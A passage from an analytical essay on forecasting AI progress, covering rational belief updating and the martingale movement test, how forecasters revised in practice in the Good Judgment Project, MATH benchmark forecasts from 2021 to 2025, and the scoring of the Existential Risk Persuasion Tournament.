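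(1/4) × (0.30/0.10) = 3/4.

Odds of 3 to 4 correspond to a probability of 43%.

If the score had not appeared, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.70/0.90 and the forecast would have dropped to 16%. The forecaster gave the score a 14% chance overall, and 0.14 × 43% + 0.86 × 16% equals the original 20%, apart from rounding. An absence of surprises is therefore weak evidence too. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives an example. Its author had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 quite plausible, didn't see it, and lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research within the next few years.

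An expected result should move the forecast much less. Suppose the score had a 95% chance of appearing if AI is going to reach the milestone and a 90% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.06, so seeing the score raises the forecast from 20% to 21%. More generally, if a forecaster gives a result a probability of r, seeing it can raise a forecast of p to at most p/r, because otherwise the average of the possible later forecasts would exceed p. Here r is 91%, so the forecast could not rise above 22% whatever the likelihood ratio. If the score did not appear, the forecast would change more, falling to 11%.

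How much a forecast should move depends on how surprising the result was to the forecaster, so the 2022 jump in MATH scores did not by itself determine the size of the revision. A surprising result can also be uninformative. For example, a model that has seen the test answers will score well whether or not the milestone is near, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

A result that is close to a forecast can still be surprising if it comes early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey in which the LEAP panel predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Task length is measured by the time a human expert needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, the evaluation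 organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours. This was close to what the experts expected for December, and nearly eight months remained for someone to beat it, so an expert who had already answered 3.4 hours had good reason to go higher.

Laboratories usually announce several scores for a new model at once, so a forecaster can easily count the same evidence twice. If models that get the first score nearly always get the second, the second adds almost no new evidence.

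### How much movement is too much

The martingale condition also limits how much a forecast should move over its lifetime. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, add up the squared changes in a probability from the first forecast until the outcome sends it to 0 or 100%. For a rational forecaster who starts at p, the expected total is

p(1 − p).

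Their simplest example is the probability that two coin tosses both come up heads, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero, a squared change of 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50%, then moves to 0% or 100% after the second toss, and the squared changes add up to 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected total is 3/16, or 0.25 × 0.75.

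The quantity p(1 − p) measures uncertainty. It is largest at 50% and zero once the answer is known. If a forecast moves from p to q, the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty works out as

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The expected value of the right-hand side is zero, because q equals p on average. Expected movement therefore equals the expected reduction in uncertainty at every step. If the forecaster eventually learns the answer, no uncertainty remains, so the expected total movement equals the initial uncertainty.

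The olympiad example with a 20% chance at each of five contests gives the following totals.

| First AI gold | Path of the forecast (%) | Chance of this path | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contest | 67 → 100 | 20.0% | 0.107 |
| Second contest | 67 → 59 → 100 | 16.0% | 0.174 |
| Third contest | 67 → 59 → 49 → 100 | 12.8% | 0.279 |
| Fourth contest | 67 → 59 → 49 → 36 → 100 | 10.2% | 0.443 |
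| Fifth contest | 67 → 59 → 49 → 36 → 20 → 100 | 8.2% | 0.699 |
| None of the five | 67 → 59 → 49 → 36 → 20 → 0 | 32.8% | 0.099 |

The probability-weighted average of the totals is 0.220, which is 0.672 × 0.328. The largest total is seven times the smallest, even though the forecaster makes no mistake in any row.

Too much movement, on average over many questions, means that forecasters keep changing their minds without becoming correspondingly more certain. Too little means that they become confident without having moved enough to justify it. Augenblick and Rabin connect these patterns to four errors. In the benchmark example, where the right answer was a move from 20% to 43%, the errors could look like this:

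- Overreaction: a forecaster squares the likelihood ratio and goes to 69%.
- Base-rate neglect: a forecaster discounts the starting odds, by taking their square root, and goes to 60%.
- Underreaction: a forecaster takes the square root of the likelihood ratio and goes to only 30%.
- Confirmation bias: a forecaster squares the starting odds, and so exaggerates the initial view, and ends up at 16% despite the favourable evidence.

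Overreaction and base-rate neglect produce too much movement on average, and the other two produce too little.

A single question can reveal only extreme excess movement. For a forecast that starts at 50%, the expected sum of squared changes is 0.25, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster will exceed about 2.07 at most 5% of the time. Exceeding that threshold would take more than fifty swings of 20 points. Too little movement on one question proves nothing, because if the chance of success accrues in tiny daily amounts and success never comes, a rational forecast can slide from 50% to zero in steps so small that their squares add up to almost nothing.

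The test still works on occasional copies of the forecasts, provided that one adds the final outcome, because the probabilities on those dates also form a martingale with the same expected total. Noise is a bigger problem. If a thinly traded market price varies randomly around a sensible value with a standard deviation of 3 points, each daily reading adds about 0.0018 to the total. A hundred readings add 0.18, more than the 0.16 expected over the whole life of a forecast that starts at 20%. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to AI agents, warns of a similar effect, in which noise that pushes one change up pushes the next one down, so even a rational agent can appear to overreact. Stale forecasts create the opposite problem for a community prediction, which may move slowly towards a value that its active forecasters reached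 weeks earlier.

For date questions, the test requires a measure of the forecaster's initial uncertainty, because the squared changes in the mean date should add up, on average, to the initial variance. If the initial standard deviation is three years, the expected total is 9, which could come from nine revisions of one year each or a single revision of three years. If a page shows only a central date, no sequence of revisions is suspicious in itself, because a wide enough distribution could make any sequence likely.

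This limits what one can infer from reversals in expert opinion. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, tracked when named forecasters expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Only one of them moved his date earlier during 2025, but everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved theirs earlier. They may have overreacted, first in one direction and then in the other. But they were all reacting to the same few model releases, so their agreement is closer to one observation than to a dozen.

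### How forecasters revise in practice

The best data come from the Good Judgment Project, the research team that won IARPA's geopolitical tournament of 2011 to 2015. Augenblick and Rabin examined 593,218 of the project's probability estimates, made by 3,408 people about 291 events, and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Random error in the reported numbers would have to be implausibly large to explain this. The excess also seems to be a personal trait. Among people who made an above-average number of estimates, excess movement in one half of the year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the other. Prices on Betfair, a betting exchange, moved only about 5% too much across 286,257 sporting events.

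In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) used data from the same project to study how revision relates to accuracy. Their main sample was 515 people who worked alone on up to 481 questions, half of which lasted less than 81 days. The average participant made an initial forecast and one revision per question, and the average revision was 20 percentage points. Superforecasters, who by then worked in teams, averaged 5.1 forecasts per question and 11 points per revision.

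To avoid circularity, the study measured each person's habits on one half of the questions and accuracy on the other half. People who made frequent, small revisions had an average Brier score of 0.146 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.216 for people who made rare, large ones. An earlier analysis, *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), identified frequent updating as a key predictor of accuracy. Re-entering the same number was weakly associated with lower accuracy, so the advantage of frequent revisers didn't come from merely visiting the page.

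How often forecasters revise and how much they revise seem to reflect different skills. Frequent revisers were no better than others on their first forecast, but they clicked on more news links and improved while the question was open. People who made small revisions were more accurate from the start and had less to correct. So a poor forecaster can't become a good one just by making smaller revisions. When Atanasov and colleagues shrank everyone's revisions by up to 30% in a simulation, the Brier scores of the final forecasts got worse by up to 4%. Enlarging the revisions by 20–30% improved the scores by 0.3%.

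The project randomly assigned about half of the participants to an hour of training, which taught them to start from base rates and combine several sources. Trained participants were more accurate than untrained ones and made revisions that were 12% smaller, although the training didn't tell them to make small revisions. The smaller revisions statistically accounted for 29% of the gain in accuracy.

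The simulation suggests slight underreaction, but the movement test found too much volatility in the same tournament. The exception was people who made small revisions, who came close to the rational benchmark. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) may explain both results. It reports that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. A forecaster with both habits would revise too much on most days and too little on the few days when strong evidence arrives.

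In summer 2025 and again nine months later, in spring 2026, the LEAP panel predicted how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-level scale, on which credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. The average expert who answered both times moved up by only 0.20 levels. But among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Much of this movement cancelled out in the average.

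### Fields that advance in jumps

Forecasting AI progress may call for different habits from forecasting geopolitics. Benchmark scores can stay flat for months and then jump when a laboratory releases a model. Atanasov and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply in settings where large shifts are common, such as clinical drug trials, whose results become public in a few highly informative steps. They doubt that the slow pace of politics explains their results, because the tournament included the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis.

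In about 73% of the tournament's questions, timing mattered and the status quo prevailed. On these, people who made small revisions were clearly more accurate. On the remaining questions the association was a third as strong and not statistically significant, though this analysis had only 165 forecasters compared with 482. The difference makes sense, because someone who trims a forecast a little every week looks skilful if the deadline passes without the event, but has moved in the wrong direction if the event happens. Findings from a tournament in which little changed are therefore a doubtful guide to milestones that AI actually reaches.

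There is no mathematical reason to favour small steps either. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, a post about the probability of an AI catastrophe, argues for many one-point revisions by modelling beliefs as a random walk. A forecast that starts at 20% has an expected total movement of 0.16, measured as the sum of squared changes, which allows for 1,600 revisions of one point or sixteen of ten points. A commenter also objected that there is no reason for complex events to unfold like a random walk. The martingale condition fixes the average change at zero but doesn't determine how the evidence arrives.

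In a field that advances in jumps, a good forecast may stay flat for long periods and change sharply a few times. Suppose a forecast is at 20% and a new result appears that is 30 times as likely if AI will reach the milestone as if it won't. The forecast should go to 88% at once. A forecaster who instead moved up 11 points a month, the superforecasters' average step, would need more than six months to get there, and anyone watching could predict the direction of every step.

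## The MATH dataset, 2021 to 2025

In August 2021, the best AI system solved 6.9% of the test problems in the MATH dataset. Steinhardt, who had helped create the dataset, paid for a contest on Hypermind about how quickly that score would rise. Contestants predicted the best score as of 30 June in each of the next four years. Their combined forecasts were 12.7% for 2022, about 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Their range for 2025 was roughly 40% to 60%, and even the low end was nearly six times the 2021 score.

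Steinhardt found this forecast startlingly bold. An olympiad gold medallist had scored about 90% on the problems, and Steinhardt thought most people would get fewer than half of them right. When his group released the dataset, at least one person had told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what machine learning could do. He wasn't sure his own range for 2025 would have reached 50%. The crowd's trend seemed to lead to about 80% by 2028, which he called "wild". He still assumed the forecasters were right and he was wrong. Eli Lifland, a generalist forecaster who entered the contest, thought this too deferential and predicted slower progress than the crowd did.

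### What Minerva did differently

On 30 June 2022, the day the first question resolved, Google announced that its Minerva model had scored 50.3% on MATH. Google had made Minerva by further training PaLM, a general-purpose language model, on mathematical text from web pages and research papers. The largest version had 540 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Minerva wrote out its reasoning before giving an answer, a technique called *chain of thought*. The researchers generated 64 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer.

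This majority vote made a large difference. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the paper on Minerva, gives a score of 33.6% for the same model with one attempt per problem. Voting helps because a problem can have many wrong answers but usually has very few right ones. If a model finds the right answer in 30% of its attempts and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, about 19 of 64 solutions will agree on the right answer and about 6 on the most common wrong one, so the vote almost always succeeds. The vote fails if one wrong answer is more common than the right one, however many solutions the model generates. With 64 solutions per problem, Minerva reached 97% of the accuracy it would have reached with far more solutions.

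Voting can't explain the forecasters' error, though, because the single-attempt score of 33.6% was higher than even the crowd's forecast for June 2024. The smallest Minerva model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 14.1% on single attempts, also above the forecast of 12.7%.

### Where the result fell in the distributions

The Hypermind crowd had given 90% of its probability to a range that ended well below the actual MATH score of 50.3%. The contest also covered three other benchmarks, and the result fell outside the crowd's 90% range on one of them, MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from high-school to professional level. Language models scored 67.5% on MMLU, compared with a forecast of 57.1%. But the crowd slightly overestimated progress on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures, where the best score was 66.6% and the forecast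 was 70.4%.

Lifland did worse than the crowd on MATH because he had expected less progress. His *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022) reports that he finished 70th of 146 in the contest's first round. He missed badly on two questions but still placed slightly above average because most other forecasters also missed badly.

Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. Minerva's score was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, so the group had given roughly a 25% chance that the best score in 2026 would be higher. A consistent forecaster would have given no greater chance of exceeding Minerva's score by June 2022, and presumably a much smaller one.

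### Small prizes, capped curves and a one-day coincidence

Contestants may not have tried very hard because the prizes were small, although Samotsvety's forecasters earned a high hourly rate and still expected much slower progress. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years, and 60 to 70 people took part, so the average payout was about $20 per person for each year's question. The average for 2022 was lower because later years had larger prizes. The contest offered $3,000 for 2022 across six questions, including two on computing power. Split evenly, this comes to less than $10 per person for the MATH forecast. The prizes also discouraged contestants from sharing their reasoning, since they were competing for the same money.

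Hypermind's interface is a better excuse, because it limited the standard deviation of a forecast and so kept contestants from making their distributions as wide as they wanted. For MATH in 2022, however, they also needed a lopsided distribution. A bell curve centred on 12.7% needs a standard deviation of about 23 points to give scores above 50.3% even a 5% chance, and it then puts 29% of its probability on impossible scores below zero. A forecaster could instead put 90% of the probability close to 12% and spread the other 10% evenly between 15% and 90%, which gives scores above 50.3% a 5.3% chance.

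Hypermind, unlike Metaculus, did not let people build such a forecast from several curves. Lifland said he would probably have given more weight to high scores if he could have combined curves. But he hadn't used the full width Hypermind allowed on this question, and he thought it 90% likely that 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. He thought the cap on width mattered more for MMLU, where he gave a 40% chance that removing it would have brought the result inside his 90% range. Samotsvety used software without any such limits, so neither the cap nor the prizes can explain its forecast.

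As far as Steinhardt could learn, the timing was a coincidence. The best score before Minerva was still about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been about 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low. Any judgment of the forecasters based on the 2022 question alone therefore depends heavily on its closing date. But even with the earlier date, Minerva would have beaten the crowd's forecast for June 2023 a year early and come within two points of its forecast for 2025.

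More likely, the forecasters treated the 6.9% score as a sign of how hard the problems were, when few people had yet tried to solve them with language models. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, pointed out that the only results available were from a fine-tuned GPT-2 and from GPT-3 prompted with a few examples, and that neither used chain of thought or voting. He cited LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. Evans said he would have put the chance of an 80% score on MATH above 5%, but acknowledged that he was judging in hindsight.

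Lifland accepted the criticism and said he had underestimated how many easy improvements people would find after GPT-3 drew attention to language models. He had also given too little weight to how fast scores on new language benchmarks usually rise. After Minerva, he moved his median date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033. He said he had no clear model for revising a date after a surprising benchmark score and was adjusting by intuition. He warned against concluding from two benchmarks that AI forecasts are generally too cautious, because an earlier analysis of Metaculus questions had found weak evidence of the opposite.

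### Steinhardt's own forecast for June 2023

Steinhardt had criticised machine-learning researchers, himself included, for not writing their predictions down in advance. In July 2022 he published a distribution for the best MATH score on 30 June 2023, after he and his research group had spent an hour looking at the question from three angles.

Scores on MATH had been rising by about 2.9 points a month, and at that pace would reach 85% by June 2023. On other benchmarks, progress had usually slowed after a large initial gain. At 60% of the earlier pace, the MATH score would reach 71% by the same date.

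The second was the chance that nothing would happen. The group counted six papers since the start of 2019 in which a new language model had set records across many tasks, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is

e^(−1.7) ≈ 18%.

For major papers on mathematics, the group guessed a rate of 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of none in a year. If the two areas were independent, the chance of no major paper in either would be 6%. Steinhardt doubled this to 12%, because quiet periods in the two areas probably coincide and the developers of a new model might not test it on MATH.

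The third was a list of possible improvements to Minerva. The group thought an increase of 14 points was easy to imagine and 21 fairly plausible. They also found that the 62-billion-parameter Minerva model solved at least 68% of problems correctly in at least one of 256 attempts, so a better way of picking out the right attempt could raise the score a lot.

Steinhardt combined these by intuition and then moved his forecast towards the Metaculus community prediction, which had a median of 74% and an upper quartile of 83%. His final forecast was about a point below the Metaculus median. Because he partly followed Metaculus, the two forecasts should not count as independent successes or failures.

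### What produced the 69.6%

The best eligible score on 30 June 2023 was 69.6%. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) places this at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so he had expected slightly more progress. The result came from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI paper that used a version of GPT-4.

Steinhardt compared his list of possible improvements with his best guess at what had caused the gain, because a forecaster can predict the total correctly and still be wrong about its causes. All figures are in percentage points.

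| Source of improvement | Expected in July 2022 | Estimated contribution in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Better method than majority vote | 8 easily, up to 25 | 0 (worth about 10, but ineligible) |
| More mathematical training data | about 5 | −1 (GPT-4 got less than Minerva) |
| Better chain of thought | 3–5, up to 10 | 8 |
| Better balance of model size and training data | 4, but probably wouldn't happen | 4 |
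| Larger model | about 2, uncertain | 5 |
| More training data in general | not considered | 2 |
| Total | 14 easily | 18 |

(The two record scores are actually 19.3 points apart.)

The gain from chain of thought seems to have come partly from training, whereas Steinhardt had mostly been thinking of better prompts. Lightman and colleagues had GPT-4 write solutions to training problems, kept those with the correct final answer and trained the model on them. They did this only to make the model put each step on its own line, so that the steps were easier to check. Steinhardt suspects that it also made the model better at mathematics, because a similar method had raised another model's score on a set of grade-school problems from 74% to 82%.

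He rates his reasoning as "good but not great". He had identified most of the sources that mattered, but had forgotten that newer models usually train on more data and that a new model can be worse than its predecessor in some respects. He had also expected only some of the improvements on his list to happen, but most did. The comparison is less informative than it looks because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or described its training data in any detail. The last column is therefore guesswork by someone who already knew the total, and a different split could have fitted 18 points just as well.

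### Metaculus and Hypermind on the same question

Metaculus and Hypermind both asked for forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. Steinhardt judged that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had and that Hypermind had done worst, behind even the two groups of participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, and the result was 86.4%, far outside its forecasters' distribution. They had less excuse than before, because their forecasts closed on 14 August 2022, about a month after the Metaculus forecast that Steinhardt used for the comparison, and he had already said publicly that their MMLU median looked too low.

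On MATH, though, Steinhardt thought Hypermind had beaten Metaculus. In mid-July, Hypermind's median was 64.1%, 5.5 points below the result, while Metaculus's was 74%, 4.4 points above it. Hypermind's median was further from the result, but its distribution was narrower and still contained it.

The *logarithmic score*, a proper scoring rule for distributions, shows how this can happen. It depends on how much probability density a forecast put on the actual result. Suppose both forecasts were bell curves, with a standard deviation of 13 points for Metaculus, which roughly fits its upper quartile, and 6 points for Hypermind, which is only an illustration. The Hypermind curve is about 1.5 times as high at 69.6%. If progress had continued at its earlier pace and reached 85%, the Metaculus curve would have been about 140 times as high there. A narrow forecast scores slightly higher when the result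 falls inside it and much lower when the result falls outside, which is roughly what happened to Hypermind on MATH and MMLU.

A participant in the Hypermind contest, commenting on Steinhardt's assessment, suggested that the contest was weak partly because its forecasters were less informed. He also recalled that the site displayed the current best scores, which probably led uninformed forecasters to predict lower scores. He had stayed out of the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result months before the public did. One commenter wanted him to have used that knowledge to make the forecast more accurate, and another replied that anyone who promises to keep a result secret also has a duty not to trade on it.

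Metaculus's MATH forecast looks worse on Metaculus's own page than in Steinhardt's assessment. In an undated copy of Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the quartiles for June 2023 are 70.7%, 76.3% and 79.5%, presumably from the last distribution before forecasting closed. The result is just below the lower quartile, which should happen on about a quarter of a calibrated crowd's questions, so it isn't evidence of a serious error. But this forecast is narrower than the one from July 2022, and its median is further from the result.

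### From 69.6% to 94.8%

Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, had asked Metaculus users a similar question about the end of 2024. The question opened in December 2021, six months before Minerva, and resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. According to Metaculus, the final community prediction had a median of 95.05% and quartiles of 92.9% and 97.2%.

This near-perfect match is little evidence of foresight, because OpenAI had announced its o1 model in September 2024 with a score of about 95%, and forecasters had more than three months to use that result. The community's score on the question is little evidence of foresight for the same reason. Metaculus gives it 55.3, compared with 7.1 for the June 2023 question, on a scale where a flat distribution earns zero. The platform averages this score over the time a question is open, so a long period in which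 everyone knows the answer raises it.

The forecasts from July 2022 are a better test. On the question that Steinhardt had also answered, the Metaculus community then expected 83% in June 2024 and 88% in June 2025. A straight line between the two gives about 85.5% for the end of 2024, roughly 9 points below the 94.8% result. The community therefore slightly overestimated progress in the first year after Minerva and underestimated it over the next eighteen months. It still came much closer than the Hypermind contestants of 2021, who forecast 52% for June 2025. If the 94.8% result counts for that question too, their forecast was at least 42.8 points too low.

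One undated copy of that question's Metaculus page shows it as closed on 29 June 2025 and awaiting resolution, which was scheduled for 29 August. The copy that gives the June 2023 quartiles also gives quartiles of 94.7%, 97.2% and 98.8% for a date that was still open. Scores at that level would put the benchmark close to saturation.

### Test problems, calculators and code

The answer for June 2023 depended on a rule that allowed any training that did not use the test problems. Steinhardt made the final decision in unclear cases. In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, he admitted that it was "perhaps a bit sketchy" to both make a forecast and resolve it.

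Lightman and colleagues scored higher than 69.6% in the same paper by replacing the majority vote with a *reward model*, a second model that rates each solution, and picking the solution with the highest rating. One kind of reward model is trained only on whether the final answer is right. The other kind learns to judge each step from solutions that people have labeled up to the first mistake. The researchers rate a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that its individual steps are correct. Five steps at 95% each give a rating of 77%, which falls to 24% if one of the five is at 30% instead.

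According to Steinhardt, this improved the score by about 10 points, but he excluded it because the reward model had trained on data that the rules did not allow. Including it would have put the answer close to 80%, near the upper quartile of Metaculus's last distribution, whereas the actual answer was just below the lower quartile. It would also have been well above Steinhardt's own median, making his forecast look too cautious. He made the ruling himself, but the rule was in the question from the start, and excluding a model that has trained on test problems is standard practice.

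The dispute about calculators was harder to settle. In August 2023, a paper reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. The result came too late for the June question, but readers of Steinhardt's assessment argued about whether it would have counted. One commenter, who had helped collect the human scores on MATH, said it would not, because the people taking the test had worked without calculators, as contestants do in the American competitions that many of the problems come from. He had made the same point in early 2022 in a comment on Barnett's question.

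His main argument was that using code changes what the problems measure. Suppose a problem asks for the smallest positive whole number n for which n² + n + 41 is not prime. A person might notice that n = 40 gives 40 × 41 + 41 = 41², but then has to rule out every smaller number. A short script can try 1, 2, 3 and so on until it reaches 40. Many answers in one of the competitions are numbers below 1,000, so a program can often check every possibility, and a high score then shows only that the model can set up the search.

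Another commenter replied that a language model runs on a computer anyway, and could in principle contain something like a calculator among its parameters. The first commenter answered that exams ban calculators without banning mental arithmetic, and that the same distinction is clear enough for AI. This seems right as a description of what MATH was designed to test. Someone who wants to know which problems AI systems can solve in practice has more reason to allow the code.

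Forecasters needed to know which rule applied, and the two Metaculus questions differed on this. The ban was in a comment under Barnett's question, where a newcomer could easily miss it. Steinhardt's question had no such restriction in its text. In July 2022 he had listed calculators among the possible improvements to Minerva, and gave a 50% chance that someone would try one if a large company published another paper on mathematics. Had the 84.3% result appeared two months earlier, it could have counted for Steinhardt's question but not for Barnett's, and the June 2023 answer would have been above the upper quartile of the community's July 2022 forecast.

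## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its 2025 scoring

The people who forecast MATH scores on Metaculus and Hypermind had volunteered, so their mistakes may partly reflect who turned up. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited two kinds of forecaster on purpose for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants comprised 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to humanity. (Two posts about the tournament give these numbers the other way round.)

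The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, and whether accurate short-term forecasters have distinctive views about long-term risks. For the second aim, they needed questions that would resolve within a few years. These included the best MATH score in 2024 and the year an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Alone, then in teams

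Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up of only superforecasters or only experts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second round of debate, and then everyone forecast again.

Participants could win prizes for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For questions that won't resolve for decades, the organisers used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for correctly predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

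Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of debate didn't materially change either side's views on the largest risks. Superforecasters did move closer to each other. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, examines forecasts of when an "advanced AI" that passes four demanding tests would exist. The standard deviation of the superforecasters' median dates fell by 38% during the tournament, while that of the AI experts rose by 35%. The superforecasters may have learned from each other's evidence, or they may have deferred to each other. Deference would make their median less valuable, because averaging doesn't cancel shared errors.

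### MATH forecasts before and after Minerva

The median date of the first-stage forecasts was in July 2022, shortly after Minerva had raised the MATH record to 50.3%. Yet the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best score in 2024 was 55%. A forecaster who knew about Minerva and gave that figure would have had to think it very unlikely that two more years of work would add five points.

More likely, many of the superforecasters hadn't heard about Minerva. For someone who thought the record was still about 7%, a 95th percentile of 55% would have been unremarkable, since the Hypermind crowd had forecast 31% for June 2024. Steinhardt, who examined these forecasts in 2023, thought the superforecasters might have run out of time in the first stage, but also that their low figure showed poor intuitions about the benchmark. He acknowledged that the AI experts may have done better just because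 they had heard about Minerva in time.

The second set of forecasts, mostly from October, is therefore a fairer test. By then, one participant had cited the gap between Minerva's score and Hypermind's forecast of 12.7% as a warning not to underestimate progress again. The AI experts' median for 2024 had risen to 80%, and their 95th percentile was 95%. The superforecasters had also raised their forecasts substantially, but their 95th percentile was still below the experts'. In August 2023, the Metaculus community gave a 25% chance that the 2024 score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would exceed the experts'.

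Steinhardt's own forecast for 2024 had almost the same median as the experts', 80.7%, but its 95th percentile was 97.5% rather than 95%, which halved the distance to the test's maximum score of 100%. He attributed the difference to practice, because inexperienced forecasters underestimate how wide a 90% or 95% range has to be.

The superforecasters may have revised their forecasts because of the debates, because of news of Minerva, which was spreading during the same months, or both. Nobody ran the tournament without one or the other, so their effects can't be separated.

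### How a known outcome gets a probability

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* explains, participants answered questions like the one on MATH scores by giving their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. They did not state a probability for the score that eventually occurred, but an analyst can draw a curve through the five points and estimate the chance they gave to a score at least that high. The chance of exactly that score is not a useful measure because it is tiny even for an excellent forecast.

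The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives these probabilities for four AI outcomes. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

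The experts' probability of 21.4% for the MATH result is higher than their percentiles would suggest. Metaculus resolved its question about the best score before 2025 at 94.8%. Interpolating linearly between the experts' median of 80% and their 95th percentile of 95% implies only about a 6% chance of a score that high or higher.

One possible explanation is that the 21.4% is an average of individual probabilities, whereas the 80% and 95% summarise the group's percentiles. If seven of nine experts gave such a score a 5% chance and the other two gave it 80%, the mean would be 22% and the median 5%. Alternatively, the institute may have scored a lower result because of an earlier closing date or stricter rules. On the same straight line, 21.4% corresponds to a score of about 89.5%. The 21.4% therefore shows roughly how surprised the experts were, but the difference between 21% and, say, 12%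 cannot support strong conclusions.

### Three contests from a standing start

AI systems reached a gold-level olympiad score in July 2025. The experts had assigned 8.6% of their probability to dates up to then, and the superforecasters 2.3%. These forecasts have Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95 respectively, where 1 is the worst possible score.

The 2.3% depends partly on the analyst's guesses about probabilities the forecasters did not supply. Whether it is a mean or a median, more than half of the superforecasters must have given gold by July 2025 a chance below 5%, so that date fell before their 5th percentile, the earliest point they supplied. Suppose a forecaster's 5th percentile was the July 2026 contest. The chances of the first gold coming at each of the four remaining contests, up to and including that one, must then add up to 5%. If the four chances were equal, the chance of gold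 by July 2025 is 3.75%. If the chance doubled from each contest to the next, it is 2.3%.

The experts' lead on this question could also rest on very few people. Hadshar counts nine AI experts who answered the question about advanced AI and five who answered one about artificial general intelligence, compared with around 30 superforecasters on each. If nine experts also answered the olympiad question and 8.6% is their mean, that figure could come from one expert who gave gold a 60% chance and eight who gave it 2.2%. The typical expert would then have been no more accurate than the typical superforecaster.

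### Near parity on 38 questions

The superforecasters did much worse than the experts on these four outcomes, but not on the resolved questions overall, which also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was not statistically significant. It was 0.18 standard deviations, the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile in a bell-shaped distribution. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

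A group can do well overall and badly on AI because AI questions make up only part of the score. Suppose that one group has an average penalty of 0.80 on four AI questions and 0.05 on the other 34, while a second group has 0.60 and 0.08. The first group does worse on AI, but its overall average penalty is lower, at 0.129 compared with 0.135.

The results on climate technology suggest that something like this happened. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Both groups were too optimistic. The superforecasters expected slower change than the experts in both climate technology and AI, which made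 them more accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture but less accurate about AI.

### What simple rules achieved

Accuracy figures mean little without some measure of how hard the questions were. In *Yardsticks of Predictive Performance*, a study of economic forecasts, Zarnowitz (1967) argued for comparing forecasters with mechanical extrapolation as well as with perfect accuracy, which is unattainable. The institute used two mechanical rules for comparison, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

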